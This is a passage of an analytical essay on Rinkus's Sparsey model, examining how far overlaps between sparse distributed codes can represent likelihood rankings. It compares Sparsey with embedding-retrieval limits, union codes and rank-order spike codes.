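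Rinkus (2016) argues in *Sparsey* that this gives the code an advantage over a localist one. Before a localist field settles on a winner, the voltages of its cells may reflect the likelihoods of all the hypotheses. But only the winning cell spikes, so later stages receive no information about the others. In Sparsey, some of the active cells also belong to the codes of the runners-up, and their spikes affect later processing.

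A later stage could read the ranking through binary synapses. In an example with five modules of four units, Rinkus uses them to link the code of each of four items to its own target cell. When the field sends one wave of simultaneous spikes, the number that reaches each target through strengthened synapses equals the overlap between the active code and the code of that target's item. Inhibition among the targets could then make them fire in order from the largest sum to the smallest. In this example, a receiver learns at most 2 bits from each wave, because the field has only four stored codes to send and each always produces the same order. Rinkus credits each wave with log₂ 24, or 4.58 bits, by counting all 4! = 24 possible orders of four items.

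Rinkus contrasts his theory with probabilistic population codes on six points.

| | PPCs, as Rinkus describes them | Sparsey |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Graded | Binary |
| Units that take part in a code | All of them | A small, fixed number |
| Synapses | Graded | Effectively binary |
| Signal | Firing rates | A single wave of spikes |
| Tuning before learning | Usually bell-shaped | Flat |
| Noise | A problem to average out | A resource for assigning codes |

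He adds that PPCs are fundamentally localist, because each neuron separately estimates whether its preferred feature is present. That description only partly fits the code of Ma and colleagues, in which each spike changes the log probability of every stimulus. Sparsey uses noise to keep the codes of different inputs apart. Sampling codes also use noise, but to express uncertainty.

### How the field selects a code

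The readout is useful only if similar inputs have overlapping codes. Rinkus's code selection algorithm is supposed to ensure this, and it runs much the same way whether the input is new or familiar. The algorithm has six steps for a static pattern.

1. Each unit adds up the weights of its connections from the active inputs. All weights start at 0, and a weight becomes 1 the first time the input and the unit are active together.
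2. Each unit divides its sum by the number of active inputs, *n*. The result, V, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the input matches what the unit has learned.
3. The highest V in each module goes into an average over all the modules. This average is G, the familiarity of the input.
4. G sets a parameter, η, which determines how strongly the competition favours units with a high V.
5. Each unit converts its V into a relative chance of winning, ψ, through an S-shaped function whose height depends on η.
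6. Each module draws one winner at random, with probabilities ρ proportional to ψ.

In symbols, with *w* for the weights and "sig" for an S-shaped function that rises from about 0 to about 1:

$$V(i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\ \text{active}} w(j,i), \qquad G = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q} \max_{i \in q} V(i)$$

$$\eta = 1 + \chi K \left(\frac{G - G^-}{1 - G^-}\right)^{\gamma}, \qquad \psi(i) = 1 + (\eta - 1)\,\mathrm{sig}(V(i)), \qquad \rho(i) = \frac{\psi(i)}{\sum_{k \in q} \psi(k)}$$

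If G is below the threshold $G^-$, η is 1. In the simulation described below, the threshold is 0.1, γ is 2, χ is 100 and K is 8, so η rises from 1 for a completely new input to 801 for a completely familiar one.

Suppose a field of four modules with three units each receives its first input, a glimpse of a fox that activates five of 12 input cells. All the weights are 0, so every V is 0 and G is 0. Each unit has the same chance of winning, and the fox gets a random code. Learning then sets the weights from the five active inputs to the four winners to 1.

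If the same glimpse recurs, those four units have a V of 1 and the others have a V of 0, so G is 1. With the parameters in the 2010 paper, each of the four has about a 98% chance of winning again, so the whole code recurs with a probability of 0.98⁴, or about 92%. If the field instead receives a glimpse of an animal that shares three of the fox's five features, the same four units have a V of 0.6, and G is 0.6. They are still the most likely to win in their modules, but by a smaller margin, so the new code will probably keep some of them and replace others.

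This depends on the random draw. If each module chose the unit with the highest V, any input that shared a feature with the fox would receive the fox's exact code, making the two indistinguishable in the field. The random draw allows intermediate degrees of overlap between codes. Rinkus illustrates this with six modules of seven units each. In every module, one unit has a V of 1 and the rest are close to 0. He varies η by hand, and the last column of the table follows from his probabilities.

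| η | Chance that the favoured unit wins in one module | Chance that all six win | Average number of old units in the new code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 98% | 89% | 5.9 |
| 30 | 83% | 33% | 5.0 |
| 1 | 14% | less than 0.001% | 0.9 |

G has to depend on the whole field because a single module's best match could belong to either a familiar pattern or a new combination of familiar parts. Averaging over all modules helps to distinguish the two. Rinkus suggests that a neuromodulator, probably acetylcholine or noradrenaline, carries G back to every minicolumn, and that both rounds of competition (one to compute G and one to choose the winners) happen within a single cycle of the brain's gamma rhythm.

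He cites two lesion studies in support. If a brain could no longer add noise, new inputs would tend to activate old codes, so learning should suffer more than recognition. Browning and colleagues (2010) severely reduced the supply of acetylcholine to the inferotemporal cortex of macaques. The monkeys became much worse at a visual episodic memory task, but their performance on a simpler recognition task barely changed. McGaughy and colleagues (2005) removed the acetylcholine supply to the entorhinal cortex and found impaired memory for new odours but not familiar ones. Both results fit Sparsey, but they also fit the older, more general idea that acetylcholine shifts a network from retrieving memories to storing them, which requires neither random draws nor sparse codes.

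### Six stored patterns and a new one

Rinkus's main simulation used a 12-by-12 pixel grid and a coding field of 24 modules with eight units each. He presented six patterns once each. Each pattern had 12 active pixels, and no two of the six shared an active pixel. He then presented a seventh pattern, which shared 5 of its 12 active pixels with the first, 3 with the second, 2 with the third, 1 each with the fourth and fifth, and none with the sixth.

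The new pattern activated 18 of the 24 units in the first pattern's code and 12 of the 24 in the second's. The other codes were active in rough proportion to their patterns' similarity to the new one, and Rinkus describes the rankings by activity and by similarity as highly correlated. A stored pattern that shares no pixels with the new one can still have some active units, because unrelated codes in this field share three of their 24 units on average.

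The second pattern's 50% must partly reflect chance overlap between its code and the winner's, as well as its similarity to the input. The six stored patterns do not overlap, so the algorithm gave them independent random codes. An active code of 24 units can include 18 from one stored code and 12 from another only if those two codes share at least six units. Random codes would share three on average, and only about 7% of pairs would share six or more.

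Accidental sharing also inflates G. Rinkus describes G as, to a first approximation, the similarity of the input to its closest stored match. That similarity was 0.42 here, but the maximum he reports for the sigmoid implies a G of about 0.61. A unit in the codes of both the first and second patterns receives support from the pixels of both, so its V is 8/12 instead of 5/12.

Two more inputs gave the results the theory predicts. One was most similar to the second stored pattern and activated 21 of the 24 units in that pattern's code. The other was ambiguous, with half its pixels from the third pattern and half from the sixth. In almost every module, the units from these two patterns' codes tied for the highest V, and the draw chose each code's unit about half the time. The two codes were therefore about equally active, and more active than any other. They had to divide the modules between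 them because each module has only one winner, whereas in the model of cortex from the company Numenta, several complete codes can be active together.

The ranking of close competitors varies from one presentation to the next. Rinkus notes that the third pattern sometimes came out ahead of the sixth and sometimes behind it. The two codes had the same unit in three modules, and in about 21 others the choice between them was nearly a coin toss. Each code's count would then have a standard deviation of about 2.3 units, so a gap of one or two units between items is very weak evidence of which is more likely.

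### Ambiguity in sequences

In the full model, a unit also receives input from the codes active a moment earlier and from higher levels of the hierarchy. It computes V by raising its support from each source to an adjustable power and multiplying the results. The field therefore stores moments, meaning items in the context of what preceded them, so the same item gets different codes in different contexts.

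Suppose a field has learned the sequences ABC and DBE, and then receives B with nothing before it. Two stored moments fit equally well, B after A and B after D, so the active code is a mixture of about half of each. If C comes next, only ABC fits. But the units in the code for C now receive half as much support from the previous moment as they did in training. Their V might fall to about 0.5, and the field would treat a familiar sequence as a new one. To prevent this, Rinkus counts the hypotheses that tie for the highest support (two here) and increases the field's outgoing signals accordingly. This restores the missing support, and the original code for C returns. The code for E stays inactive because it gets zero support from C's pixels, and its other support is multiplied by that zero.

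The 2017 version of Rinkus's probabilistic theory reports a simulation with 19 modules of eight units and eight stored moments. The third item of a test sequence was ambiguous and activated parts of more than one stored code. The fourth item resolved the ambiguity. The simulation shows that a mixture of codes can preserve competing hypotheses until later evidence distinguishes between them, which would be impossible if the field kept only the most likely one.

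The correction applies only to ties among a few hypotheses. When more than three or four tie, Rinkus calls the field "muddled", and the model multiplies its outgoing signals by zero, because a mixture of many codes mostly adds noise to later stages. The field therefore sends nothing when the evidence is compatible with, say, ten stored moments. If it sent its full likelihood distribution, later stages should be able to identify those ten.

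### Updating in constant time

Rinkus (2013) already described both storage and probabilistic inference as constant-time operations in a conference abstract, and he regards this as Sparsey's most important computational property. None of the algorithm's steps goes through the stored items one by one. In the simulation with six patterns, the field has 144 inputs and 192 units, so it has 27,648 connections. It would use the same connections and number of steps if it had stored sixty patterns. Changing the active code changes its overlap with every stored code at once, so in this sense a single step updates the whole ranking. Applying Bayes' rule explicitly requires a separate calculation for every hypothesis.

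This comparison leaves out two requirements, the first of which is a way to read the result. The overlaps exist as soon as the code is active, but reading out the ranking as a list requires either a target cell for every item, as in Rinkus's example with four items, or comparing the active code with each stored code in turn.

Second, a constant-time search may not be a faster one. Checking a new pattern against six stored patterns pixel by pixel takes 864 comparisons, far fewer than the 27,648 operations the field needs. The exhaustive search becomes slower only beyond 192 patterns, one for each unit in the field. If the patterns and their codes were random, about 87% of the connections would have a weight of 1 by then, and most units would respond to almost anything. With sparser inputs, the weights would reach 1 more slowly and the field could be faster than exhaustive search, but the published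 example is too small to show this.

Rinkus acknowledges that the guarantee holds only below a capacity that depends on how many weights learning has set to 1. He expects the number of codes that a field can reliably retrieve to be a "vanishingly small fraction" of the possible ones, although a tiny fraction of 20⁷⁰ could still be large. As more codes accumulate, units outside the correct code also receive substantial support. When he gave these units V values between 0.2 and 0.8 to simulate an old, crowded field, the probability of choosing the correct unit was close to chance in most modules, even with η at 300. Moving the S-shaped function to the right, so that only a very high V counts, made the correct choice nearly certain in four of the six modules. The model also stops learning in a set of connections once too many of them have a weight of 1.

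### Three conditions and a flat prior

Rinkus's interpretation of overlap as likelihood depends on three conditions. The codes must be sparse and distributed, the learning rule must give similar inputs similar codes, and a stored input's similarity to the current input must be a good guide to its likelihood. The algorithm is designed to satisfy the first two. The third is an assumption about the world, which Rinkus considers reasonable for "vast regions of natural input spaces".

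There is a simple case in which it holds exactly. Suppose the current input is a noisy copy of one stored pattern, and that each of the *N* pixels has flipped independently with probability ε, which is less than one half. If the input differs from stored pattern *x* in *d* pixels, then

$$p(\text{input} \mid x) = \varepsilon^{d}\,(1-\varepsilon)^{N-d}$$

The likelihood always falls as *d* rises, so ranking patterns of equal size by shared pixels gives the same order as ranking them by likelihood.

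The simulation supports the claim that the code represents a ranking, but not that it represents calibrated likelihoods. The new pattern differed from the first stored pattern in 14 pixels and from the second in 18. With a pixel flip rate of 10% and equal priors, the posterior probability of the first is more than 0.999. With a flip rate of 40%, it is 0.72, and that of the second is 0.14. Rinkus's fractions for the same input were 0.75 and 0.5, and his algorithm does not represent the flip rate. He accepts that the fractions may look too high, but replies that "it is really only the relative values that matter" and notes that a different sigmoid would lower them.

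Outside such a case, shared pixels are often a poor guide to likelihood. A fox shifted slightly to the left may share almost no active pixels with the stored fox, while a cat in the fox's old position may share many. Rinkus calls the measure "extremely primitive" and relies on a hierarchy of coding fields, with suitable experience, to learn more complicated categories. The quality of the likelihood ranking then depends on the similarity that the hierarchy has learned.

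Reading the ranking as the order of a posterior also requires assuming a flat prior. That assumption holds in the simulation because Rinkus presented each pattern once and assumed no other knowledge of how often it occurs. In the algorithm for static patterns, a weight that is already 1 cannot increase, so storing the same pattern with the same code a hundred times leaves the same weights as storing it once. A keeper whose memory worked this way, and who had seen 60 identical cats and 10 identical foxes, would have equally strong memories of both. Context from earlier items or higher levels could act somewhat like a prior, but Rinkus has not shown that it would have the correct strength.

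### What the tests have covered

The simulations described so far used a few purpose-designed patterns to compare code overlap with input similarity. Rinkus did not specify a process that generated the inputs, so there was no true posterior to compare with the activity. The results support the claim that the algorithm roughly preserves similarity, but treating similarity as probability is still an assumption.

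Later work has not filled this gap. *Efficient Similarity-Preserving Unsupervised Learning using Modular Sparse Distributed Codes and Novelty-Contingent Noise* (2020), also by Rinkus, makes a stronger claim about overlap: if the noise is proportional to an input's novelty, the expected overlap of two codes is proportional to the similarity of their inputs. It also extends the constant-time claim to updating beliefs, but its results cover only spatial patterns. The 2023 version of the probabilistic theory repeats the simulation with six patterns, leaves out the one with sequences, and adds the example of the single wave of spikes, again with codes Rinkus chose by hand.

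The largest tests measured classification. In *Superposed Episodic and Semantic Memory via Sparse Distributed Representation*, Rinkus and Leveille (2017) trained Sparsey on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, after reducing each image to thin binary lines. Training on a single processor took under four minutes with 200 examples per digit, and Sparsey then classified 87% to 91% of test images correctly. With 800 examples per digit, training took 25 minutes and accuracy was 89%. On short videos of people walking, jumping and waving, a conventional classifier applied to Sparsey's codes recognised 60 of 90 clips (67%), compared with 10% for guessing. Rinkus and Leveille reported that the best results at the time were over 99.9% for the digits and 100% for the videos.

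They emphasise how quickly the model learned, since it saw each training example only once. The results also show that the codes retain useful similarities between real images. But a classifier needs only the best guess, and they did not check whether the order of the runners-up, or the size of the overlaps, matched how often each alternative was correct. No independent group appears to have published such a test either.

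## How much of a posterior can overlaps hold?

Even without such a test, we can use elementary counting and probability to find limits on what Sparsey's overlaps could represent. The field in Rinkus's main simulation has 24 modules of eight units each, which is small enough to work through.

### Counting the rankings

The field has 8²⁴ possible codes, which is 2⁷², and *n* items have *n*! strict rankings (rankings without ties). A readout that sees only the active code needs at least one code for each ranking it can report. The field runs out of codes between 22 and 23 items:

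$$22! \approx 1.1 \times 10^{21} \;<\; 2^{72} \approx 4.7 \times 10^{21} \;<\; 23! \approx 2.6 \times 10^{22}$$

No readout, however elaborate, can therefore distinguish every strict ranking of more than 22 items.

A readout that counts overlaps may fall well short of this. If the stored codes share no units, the winner in each module belongs to at most one of them, so the overlaps of all the items add up to at most 24. A strict ranking of seven items needs overlaps of at least 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, which add up to 21. Eight items would need 28, so seven is the limit. If the codes do share units, the total can be higher, but a shared winner raises the overlaps of several items at once, which may rule out some orders.

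Rinkus claims only that the ranking is coarse, and a coarse ranking needs fewer codes. By the same count, the field could mark any group of at most nine items, out of 1,000 stored, as the leading group. It could name the top three in order from almost 17 million items. That would be plenty for a hen-keeper who wants to know which possibility to check first. Storing probabilities takes more bits. Recording which of four levels each item's probability falls into takes two bits per item, so 72 bits are enough for 36 items. All of these figures are upper limits, since reaching them would require an ideal assignment of rankings to codes, whereas Sparsey's codes follow the similarity of the inputs.

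### Accidental overlap

Two unrelated codes pick the same unit in a given module with probability 1/8. Their overlap therefore follows a binomial distribution with 24 trials, a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of √(24 × 1/8 × 7/8), or about 1.6. A typical unrelated item has about an eighth of its code active, but when many items are stored, some will have far more.

| Active units, at least | Fraction of the code | Expected number among 1,000 unrelated items |
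|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.25 | 70 |
| 7 | 0.29 | 24 |
| 8 | 0.33 | 7 |
| 9 | 0.38 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

Suppose the evidence makes a runner-up's unit win in a quarter of the modules, and chance decides the rest. The runner-up's expected overlap with the active code is 6 + 18/8, or about 8 units. Around seven unrelated items will overlap at least that much by chance, and the active code can't distinguish them from the runner-up. Overlaps of half the code or more stand out, so the field can represent a few strong candidates but not a long tail of weak ones. The tail matters when ignoring an unlikely hypothesis would be harmful, as ignoring the fox would be for the keeper.

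Chance overlaps are less of a problem in larger fields. In a field of 70 modules with 20 cells each, the size Rinkus proposes for a macrocolumn, unrelated codes share 3.5 units on average. Two or three of 1,000 would reach 10 shared units, which is only 14% of the code.

### Noise from the draw

If an input supports two disjoint codes equally, each of the 24 independent draws is equally likely to come from either code, so each code's active fraction averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.10. The two codes tie 16% of the time, and more than half the time one leads the other by at least four units. When the true split is 60 to 40, the less probable code has more active units 11% of the time, and the two tie another 10% of the time.

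In this situation the field resembles a sampling code that takes 24 samples at once. If the keeper's three animals had disjoint codes, and each module chose among them with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the fraction of each animal's code that was active would be an unbiased estimate of its posterior probability, and the three fractions would add up to one. The hare, with a probability of 0.1, would have no active units about 8% of the time, compared with 35% for ten successive samples. But Sparsey's modules do not draw in proportion to the posterior, because their probabilities come from an S-shaped function that Rinkus designed to control how much codes overlap.

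If the field redrew its code ten times, the standard deviation of the noise would fall from 0.10 to 0.03. At one draw per gamma cycle, or about 25 milliseconds, this would take a quarter of a second and lose the advantage of a single wave of spikes. The accidental overlaps would also remain, because the stored codes don't change between draws.

Pooling many fields would reduce both problems if each field stored the same items under its own independently chosen codes. With 25 such fields, the noise from an even split falls to 0.02, and the highest of 1,000 unrelated items would typically have about 17% of its units active instead of 38%. Rinkus answers worries about capacity by pointing out that each level of cortex contains hundreds to thousands of macrocolumns, and he argues that storage should be judged across the whole hierarchy. But his fields mostly receive different parts of the input,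 so they don't all store the same items.

### A stored code always gives the same ranking

When a familiar input fully reactivates a stored code, the overlaps depend only on what the field learned earlier. The overlaps between all pairs of stored codes form a table, and reactivating an item reads out its row. If the fox's code shares 18 units with the cat's and six with the hare's, then whenever the fox's code is fully active, the cat's fraction is 0.75 and the hare's is 0.25. These fractions are the same whether the keeper sees the fox clearly at noon or has good reason to be unsure at dusk, so the row can express how similar the animals are but not how uncertain the keeper is on this occasion. A field with 1,000 stored items has 1,000 such rows, so a fully reactivated code carries at most 10 of the possible 72 bits.

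In one of his tests, Rinkus taught a field two sequences, ABCD and EFGH, and then replayed ABCD exactly. The familiarity signal G stayed at its maximum of 1 throughout. When C arrived, the code for E as the opening item of the other sequence was partly active, in a middle rank of its own, because E shares four pixels with C. Rinkus calls this appropriate, which it is as a measure of visual similarity. There was no uncertainty to represent, because the input matched a stored sequence perfectly and E had occurred only at the start of a sequence in training.

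Weak evidence does not always change the code. The algorithm divides each unit's input by the number of active input cells. If a partial view activates only five of the fox's 12 pixels, and no other stored pattern uses those five, the fox's units still get the highest possible support, so the field reactivates the same code as for a complete view.

Only departures from the stored codes can represent uncertainty about the present input. An input halfway between two stored patterns activates about half of each code, and the reduced fraction for the best match could serve as a measure of confidence. But departures can have other causes. A badger seen clearly for the first time might activate half of the cat's code and half of the fox's, and so might a blurred animal that must be one or the other. The keeper should conclude that the badger is neither. Random errors in the draw also change a few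 units even when the input is familiar. If the field is learning when a mixture occurs, it stores the mixture as the code of a new item, so the mixture then has a fixed row too.

### When similarity and probability disagree

Even without noise, the most similar stored item may not be the most probable one. Suppose the keeper's memory describes each animal by 12 yes-or-no features. Each feature has one input cell for "yes" and another for "no", so every animal activates 12 cells. Tonight's visitor matches the stored fox on ten features and the stored cat on eight. Cats are six times as common as foxes, and for simplicity we assume the visitor is one or the other.

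If the keeper misperceives each feature with probability ε, each mismatch multiplies an animal's likelihood by ε/(1 − ε). The cat has two more mismatches than the fox, so the fox's likelihood is ((1 − ε)/ε)² times the cat's.

| Chance of misperceiving a feature | Likelihood of fox divided by likelihood of cat | Posterior for fox | Posterior for cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| 40% | 2.25 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

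The shared features are the same in both rows, but the more probable animal is different. A code that depends only on similarity ranks the fox first in both good and bad light.

The order of the overlaps can also be wrong when the priors are equal. Suppose the keeper misjudges the shape of the ears 1% of the time, but each of three colour features 40% of the time. The visitor differs from the stored fox only in its ears and from the stored cat only in the three colours. It shares 11 features with the fox and nine with the cat, yet the cat is about 29 times as likely. An ideal observer would weight each feature in proportion to log((1 − ε)/ε), where ε is its error rate, so the ears would get about 11 times the weight of one colour feature. The graded weights of a probabilistic population code can do this directly. Sparsey's weights are effectively binary, so it would need some indirect method,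 such as devoting 11 input cells to the ears.

Learning could also build in the priors. In the full version of the model, weights decay after learning, but a weight decays much more slowly if the same input and unit are active together again soon afterwards. Rinkus introduced this rule to preserve regular events and let accidental ones fade. It would rightly favour the frequent cat over the rare fox. For the posterior to be correct, however, the cat's advantage would have to equal the ratio of the priors, and a rule based on how soon an event recurs does not guarantee that.

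### Turning overlaps into probabilities

The active fractions need not add up to one, and dividing them by their total does not turn them into sensible probabilities. Suppose one stored item is fully active and 999 unrelated items have an average active fraction of 1/8. The total is then about 126, so after division the perfectly matching item gets a probability of only 0.008. Subtracting the expected 1/8 from every fraction first removes the bias but not the random variation. The corrected total has a mean of about 0.9 and a standard deviation of about 2.1, so it is often negative.

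A more promising approach is to treat the overlap as a logarithm. When features flip independently at a single rate, the log likelihood falls by a fixed amount with each mismatch. If overlap is roughly proportional to similarity, it should then be proportional to log likelihood, apart from a constant, and the likelihood itself should grow exponentially with overlap:

$$p(x \mid S) \propto e^{\beta\,|S \cap S_x|}$$

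Here *S* is the active code, $S_x$ is the code of item *x*, and β is the value of one shared unit. The overlap readout is therefore a special case of the linear readout in a probabilistic population code, with binary activities and the same weight for every unit in an item's code. With β at 0.35, overlaps of 12, 10 and 7 give probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, the keeper's original posterior for cat, fox and hare.

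So three overlaps can hold a normalised posterior if the reader knows β, which depends on how reliable the evidence is and cannot be read from the active code. The exponential also magnifies noise. In an even split between two disjoint codes, the difference between their overlaps has a standard deviation of 4.9 units, and a change of that size alters the ratio of the two probabilities by a factor of 5.6. If the memory also held 1,000 unrelated items, their accidental overlaps would together take 97% of the probability at the same β, leaving 3% for the cat, the fox and the hare.

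### What the reader has to know

The same 24 active units imply different rankings depending on which codes the field has stored, so recovering the ranking requires access to both the active code and the stored codes. A complete list of the codes for 1,000 items takes 72,000 bits, a thousand times as much as the active code can carry. A brain could keep this information in the synapses onto 1,000 target cells like those in Rinkus's readout. An experimenter would have to record the response to every item before interpreting the response to any. Part of the information needed for the posterior is therefore in the reader rather than the active code, a problem that affects decoders in general.

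### Rankings from real-valued vectors

Some of these limits come from the binary units, and others apply to any population read through weighted sums. In *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*, Cover (1967) imagined an art judge who scores *n* paintings on *d* numerical attributes and ranks them by a weighted average. Cover counted how many rankings the judge can produce by changing the weights.

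Any two paintings divide the possible weightings into those that favour the first and those that favour the second. The boundaries for all the pairs cut the space of weightings into regions, and each region corresponds to one ranking. Adding another painting to *n* existing ones adds *n* boundaries, each of which splits as many regions as there are rankings of *n* paintings on *d* − 1 attributes. This gives the recurrence

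$$R(n+1, d) = R(n, d) + n\,R(n, d-1)$$

with two rankings whenever there are only two paintings or only one attribute. Four paintings with two attributes have 12 attainable rankings out of 24, and ten have 90 out of 3,628,800. Every ranking becomes attainable once *d* is at least *n* − 1. The number is the same for almost any set of paintings, but the rankings themselves are not. If one of four paintings lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no weighting can put it first or last.

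In an overlap code, the stored codes are the items being ranked, and the active code supplies the weights. The field has 192 units, but the rule of one winner per module leaves 168 independent dimensions. If the units could take any real value, 168 dimensions would be enough to produce every ranking of 169 items, given suitable stored codes. Because each unit is either on or off, the code can produce every ranking of at most 22 items.

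Real values achieve this only if the reader can detect arbitrarily small differences in score. The same issue arises in search engines that represent each document and query as a single vector, called an embedding, and return the *k* documents whose vectors have the largest dot products with the query's. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many dimensions such a system needs to be able to return every possible set of *k* documents for some query. This requires less than a full ranking, since the order within the set does not matter.

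They required every document in the set to outscore every other document by at least 2γ. Queries for different sets must then lie at least 2γ apart, and only a limited number of points that far apart fit on a sphere. For *n* documents and vectors of length one, the dimension must satisfy

$$d \ge \frac{\log \binom{n}{k}}{\log(1 + 1/\gamma)}$$

With γ at 0.1 and a million documents, an embedding needs at least 12 dimensions for sets of two, 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 dimensions.

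Weller and colleagues then left out language and adjusted the vectors directly by gradient descent, training on the correct answers. For each number of dimensions, they added documents until the procedure could no longer retrieve every pair. Retrieving every pair from 100 documents took more than 18 dimensions, although the formula requires only four. Extrapolating the trend gave a limit of about 4 million documents for 1,024 dimensions.

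The LIMIT test has 50,000 short descriptions of people's tastes and 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes X?". Each question has two correct answers, and almost every pair of 46 people is the answer to some question. The embedding models struggled to get 20% of the correct people into their first 100 results. When the search was limited to those 46 people, the best model's top two results still included fewer than 60% of the correct ones. The top two results from BM25, an older method that matches words and in effect uses very long sparse vectors, included 98%. BM25's advantage depended on the questions and descriptions sharing words, and its score fell by almost 90% when synonyms replaced the shared words.

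### Possible codes and learnable codes

A shortage of dimensions alone does not explain these failures. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) showed in *$\mathbb{R}^{2k}$ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* that 2*k* dimensions are enough to retrieve any set of up to *k* documents, however many documents there are. They give each document its own number *t* and the vector (*t*, *t*², …, *t*²ᵏ). To retrieve the documents at *a* and *b*, the query uses the coefficients of −(*t* − *a*)²(*t* − *b*)². Apart from a constant, each document's score is the value of this polynomial at its own *t*, which is zero for the two targets and negative for the rest. Four dimensions are therefore enough for every pair. Weller and colleagues accept in an appendix that the necessary dimension depends only on *k* if no minimum gap in score is required.

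The gaps between scores in this construction are tiny. If 1,000 documents have evenly spaced values between 0 and 1, and the targets are at 0.5 and 0.9, the document at 0.501 scores 0.00000016 below them. For larger gaps, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) showed in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that the best possible margin for sets of *k* documents out of *n* is about 1/(2√*k*), and that the number of dimensions needed to get close to it grows in proportion to *k* log(*n*/*k*). Going from a million documents to a billion therefore less than doubles the number of dimensions needed for small sets. An overlap code cannot use tiny gaps, because different fractions in the 24-module field differ by at least 1/24. *What Limits Does Quantization Place on Dense Top-$k$ Retrieval?* (2026) covers the intermediate case, in which each number in a vector has only a few possible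 values.

If there is room for the right vectors, training must be failing to find them. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (Wikum, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) kept the document vectors of two existing models fixed and computed the best query vector for each question directly. On nearly all of 20 datasets, these ideal queries retrieved more than 95% of the correct documents, while the models' own queries rarely retrieved more than 50%. On LIMIT, one model learned its training questions perfectly but found only 7% of the correct documents for new questions, although all of those documents had appeared in training.

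The same distinction applies to overlap codes. Even if some active code would produce the right ranking, Sparsey's selection rule may not choose it. The rule works module by module, using the similarity of the current input to earlier ones, and never compares the resulting ranking with a correct one.

The retrieval results also apply to pooling many fields, because adding an item's overlaps across 25 fields is mathematically the same as using one field with 600 modules. Pooling therefore reduces noise but keeps the limits of a single weighted sum. Some search systems instead store several vectors per document, find the best match for each of the query's vectors separately, and add up only those best matches. In experiments by Wikum and colleagues, one such system found 99.8% of the answers to new LIMIT questions. Garg and Shiragur (2026) proved in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* that for some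 collections a single vector must be exponentially large to rank every relevant document above every irrelevant one, while several vectors of moderate total size are enough. The target cells in Rinkus's readout only add overlaps, but a group of cortical fields might gain a similar advantage if later cells selected the best match within each field before adding.

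## In what other ways can sparse activity carry several hypotheses?

A Sparsey field always has the same number of active units, so competing hypotheses have to divide those units among them. Other models let the number of active cells grow, use the order and timing of spikes, or keep the alternatives in memory and combine them when a cue arrives.

### Superimposed codes

The most direct alternative is to activate the complete codes of all the remaining candidates at once. Ahmad and Hawkins call the result a union, in which a cell is on if it belongs to at least one candidate's code. A reader tests whether an item is in the union by checking that all of the item's cells are on. This test never misses a true member, but it can accept an item that doesn't belong if the candidates' codes together happen to cover its cells.

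Suppose each code is a random choice of *w* cells out of *n*, and the union contains *M* codes. A given cell is off in all of them with probability $(1 - w/n)^M$, so an unrelated item passes the check with probability

$$p_{\text{false}} = \left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{w}{n}\right)^{M}\right]^{w}$$

With 2,048 cells and 40 active cells per item, the results are as follows.

| Candidates in the union | Cells on, on average | Chance that an unrelated item passes |
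|---|---|---|
| 10 | 367 | 1.3 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| 50 | 1,284 | 8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 100 | 1,763 | 0.0025 |
| 200 | 2,008 | 0.46 |

A memory of 10,000 items would therefore produce about 25 of Földiák's ghost items in a union of 100, and essentially none in a union of 10. Tolerating noise makes ghosts more common. For a union of 20 items, each with 20 active cells out of 1,024, Ahmad and Hawkins estimate the chance of a false match at about one in 5 billion if all 20 cells must be on, and one in 4 million if 18 are enough.

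Synapses can form unions too. *How do neurons operate on sparse distributed representations?* (2016) considers a stretch of dendrite that has 25 synapses for each of ten patterns and responds when at least 15 of its synapses are active. If 100 of 20,000 cells are active at a time, an unrelated pattern triggers it less than once in 10¹¹ cases. The dendrite can therefore detect very reliably that one of the ten patterns has occurred, but its response doesn't show which one.

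In Hierarchical Temporal Memory, Numenta's theory of cortex, unions represent predictions. A cell enters a predictive state when one of its dendritic segments matches the current activity. If several items could come next, the cells for all of them become predictive. The next input then activates its own set of cells, and those that were also predicted stay active. The network thus keeps only the candidates consistent with both the past and the new input, which amounts to applying Bayes' rule with every probability rounded to zero or one.

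A union of codes loses the probability of each hypothesis. The keeper's posteriors A (cat 0.60, fox 0.30, hare 0.10) and B (0.90, 0.06, 0.04) produce the same union of three codes, although A calls for shutting the hen-house and B for leaving it open. The union does preserve which hypotheses are live, and its number of active cells indicates roughly how many there are. Its total activity can therefore express a crude kind of uncertainty, unlike that of a fixed-size code.

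A modeller could try to restore the weights by activating only part of each code, for instance 24 of the cat's cells, 12 of the fox's and four of the hare's. That would be an overlap code like Sparsey's, and it would have the same problem with accidental matches. About seven of every 1,000 unrelated items would share at least four cells with the 40 active ones, so the hare would be hard to distinguish from them.

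### The order of firing

Cells that receive stronger input tend to fire sooner, so the order in which cells fire can carry information, as well as which cells fire. *An associative memory for the on-line recognition and prediction of temporal sequences*, by Bose, Furber and Shapiro, uses a rank-ordered N-of-M code, in which exactly N of M cells fire and their order matters. The code is written as a vector in which the first cell to fire has the value 1 and each later cell has *k* times the value of the one before, where *k* is a constant less than 1. If cells 3, 2 and 4 out of five fire in that order, the vector is (0, *k*, 1, *k*², 0).

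Their simulations use 11 active cells out of 256. The choice of cells can carry about 62 bits, and their firing order can carry up to 25 more. In *A Sparse Distributed Memory based upon N-of-M Codes*, Furber, Bainbridge and colleagues had analysed a memory with binary synapses that stores which cells are active but not their order. In *Sparse Distributed Memory Using Rank-Order Neural Codes*, Furber, Brown and colleagues then showed that a similar memory can learn the order from a single presentation and recall it reliably.

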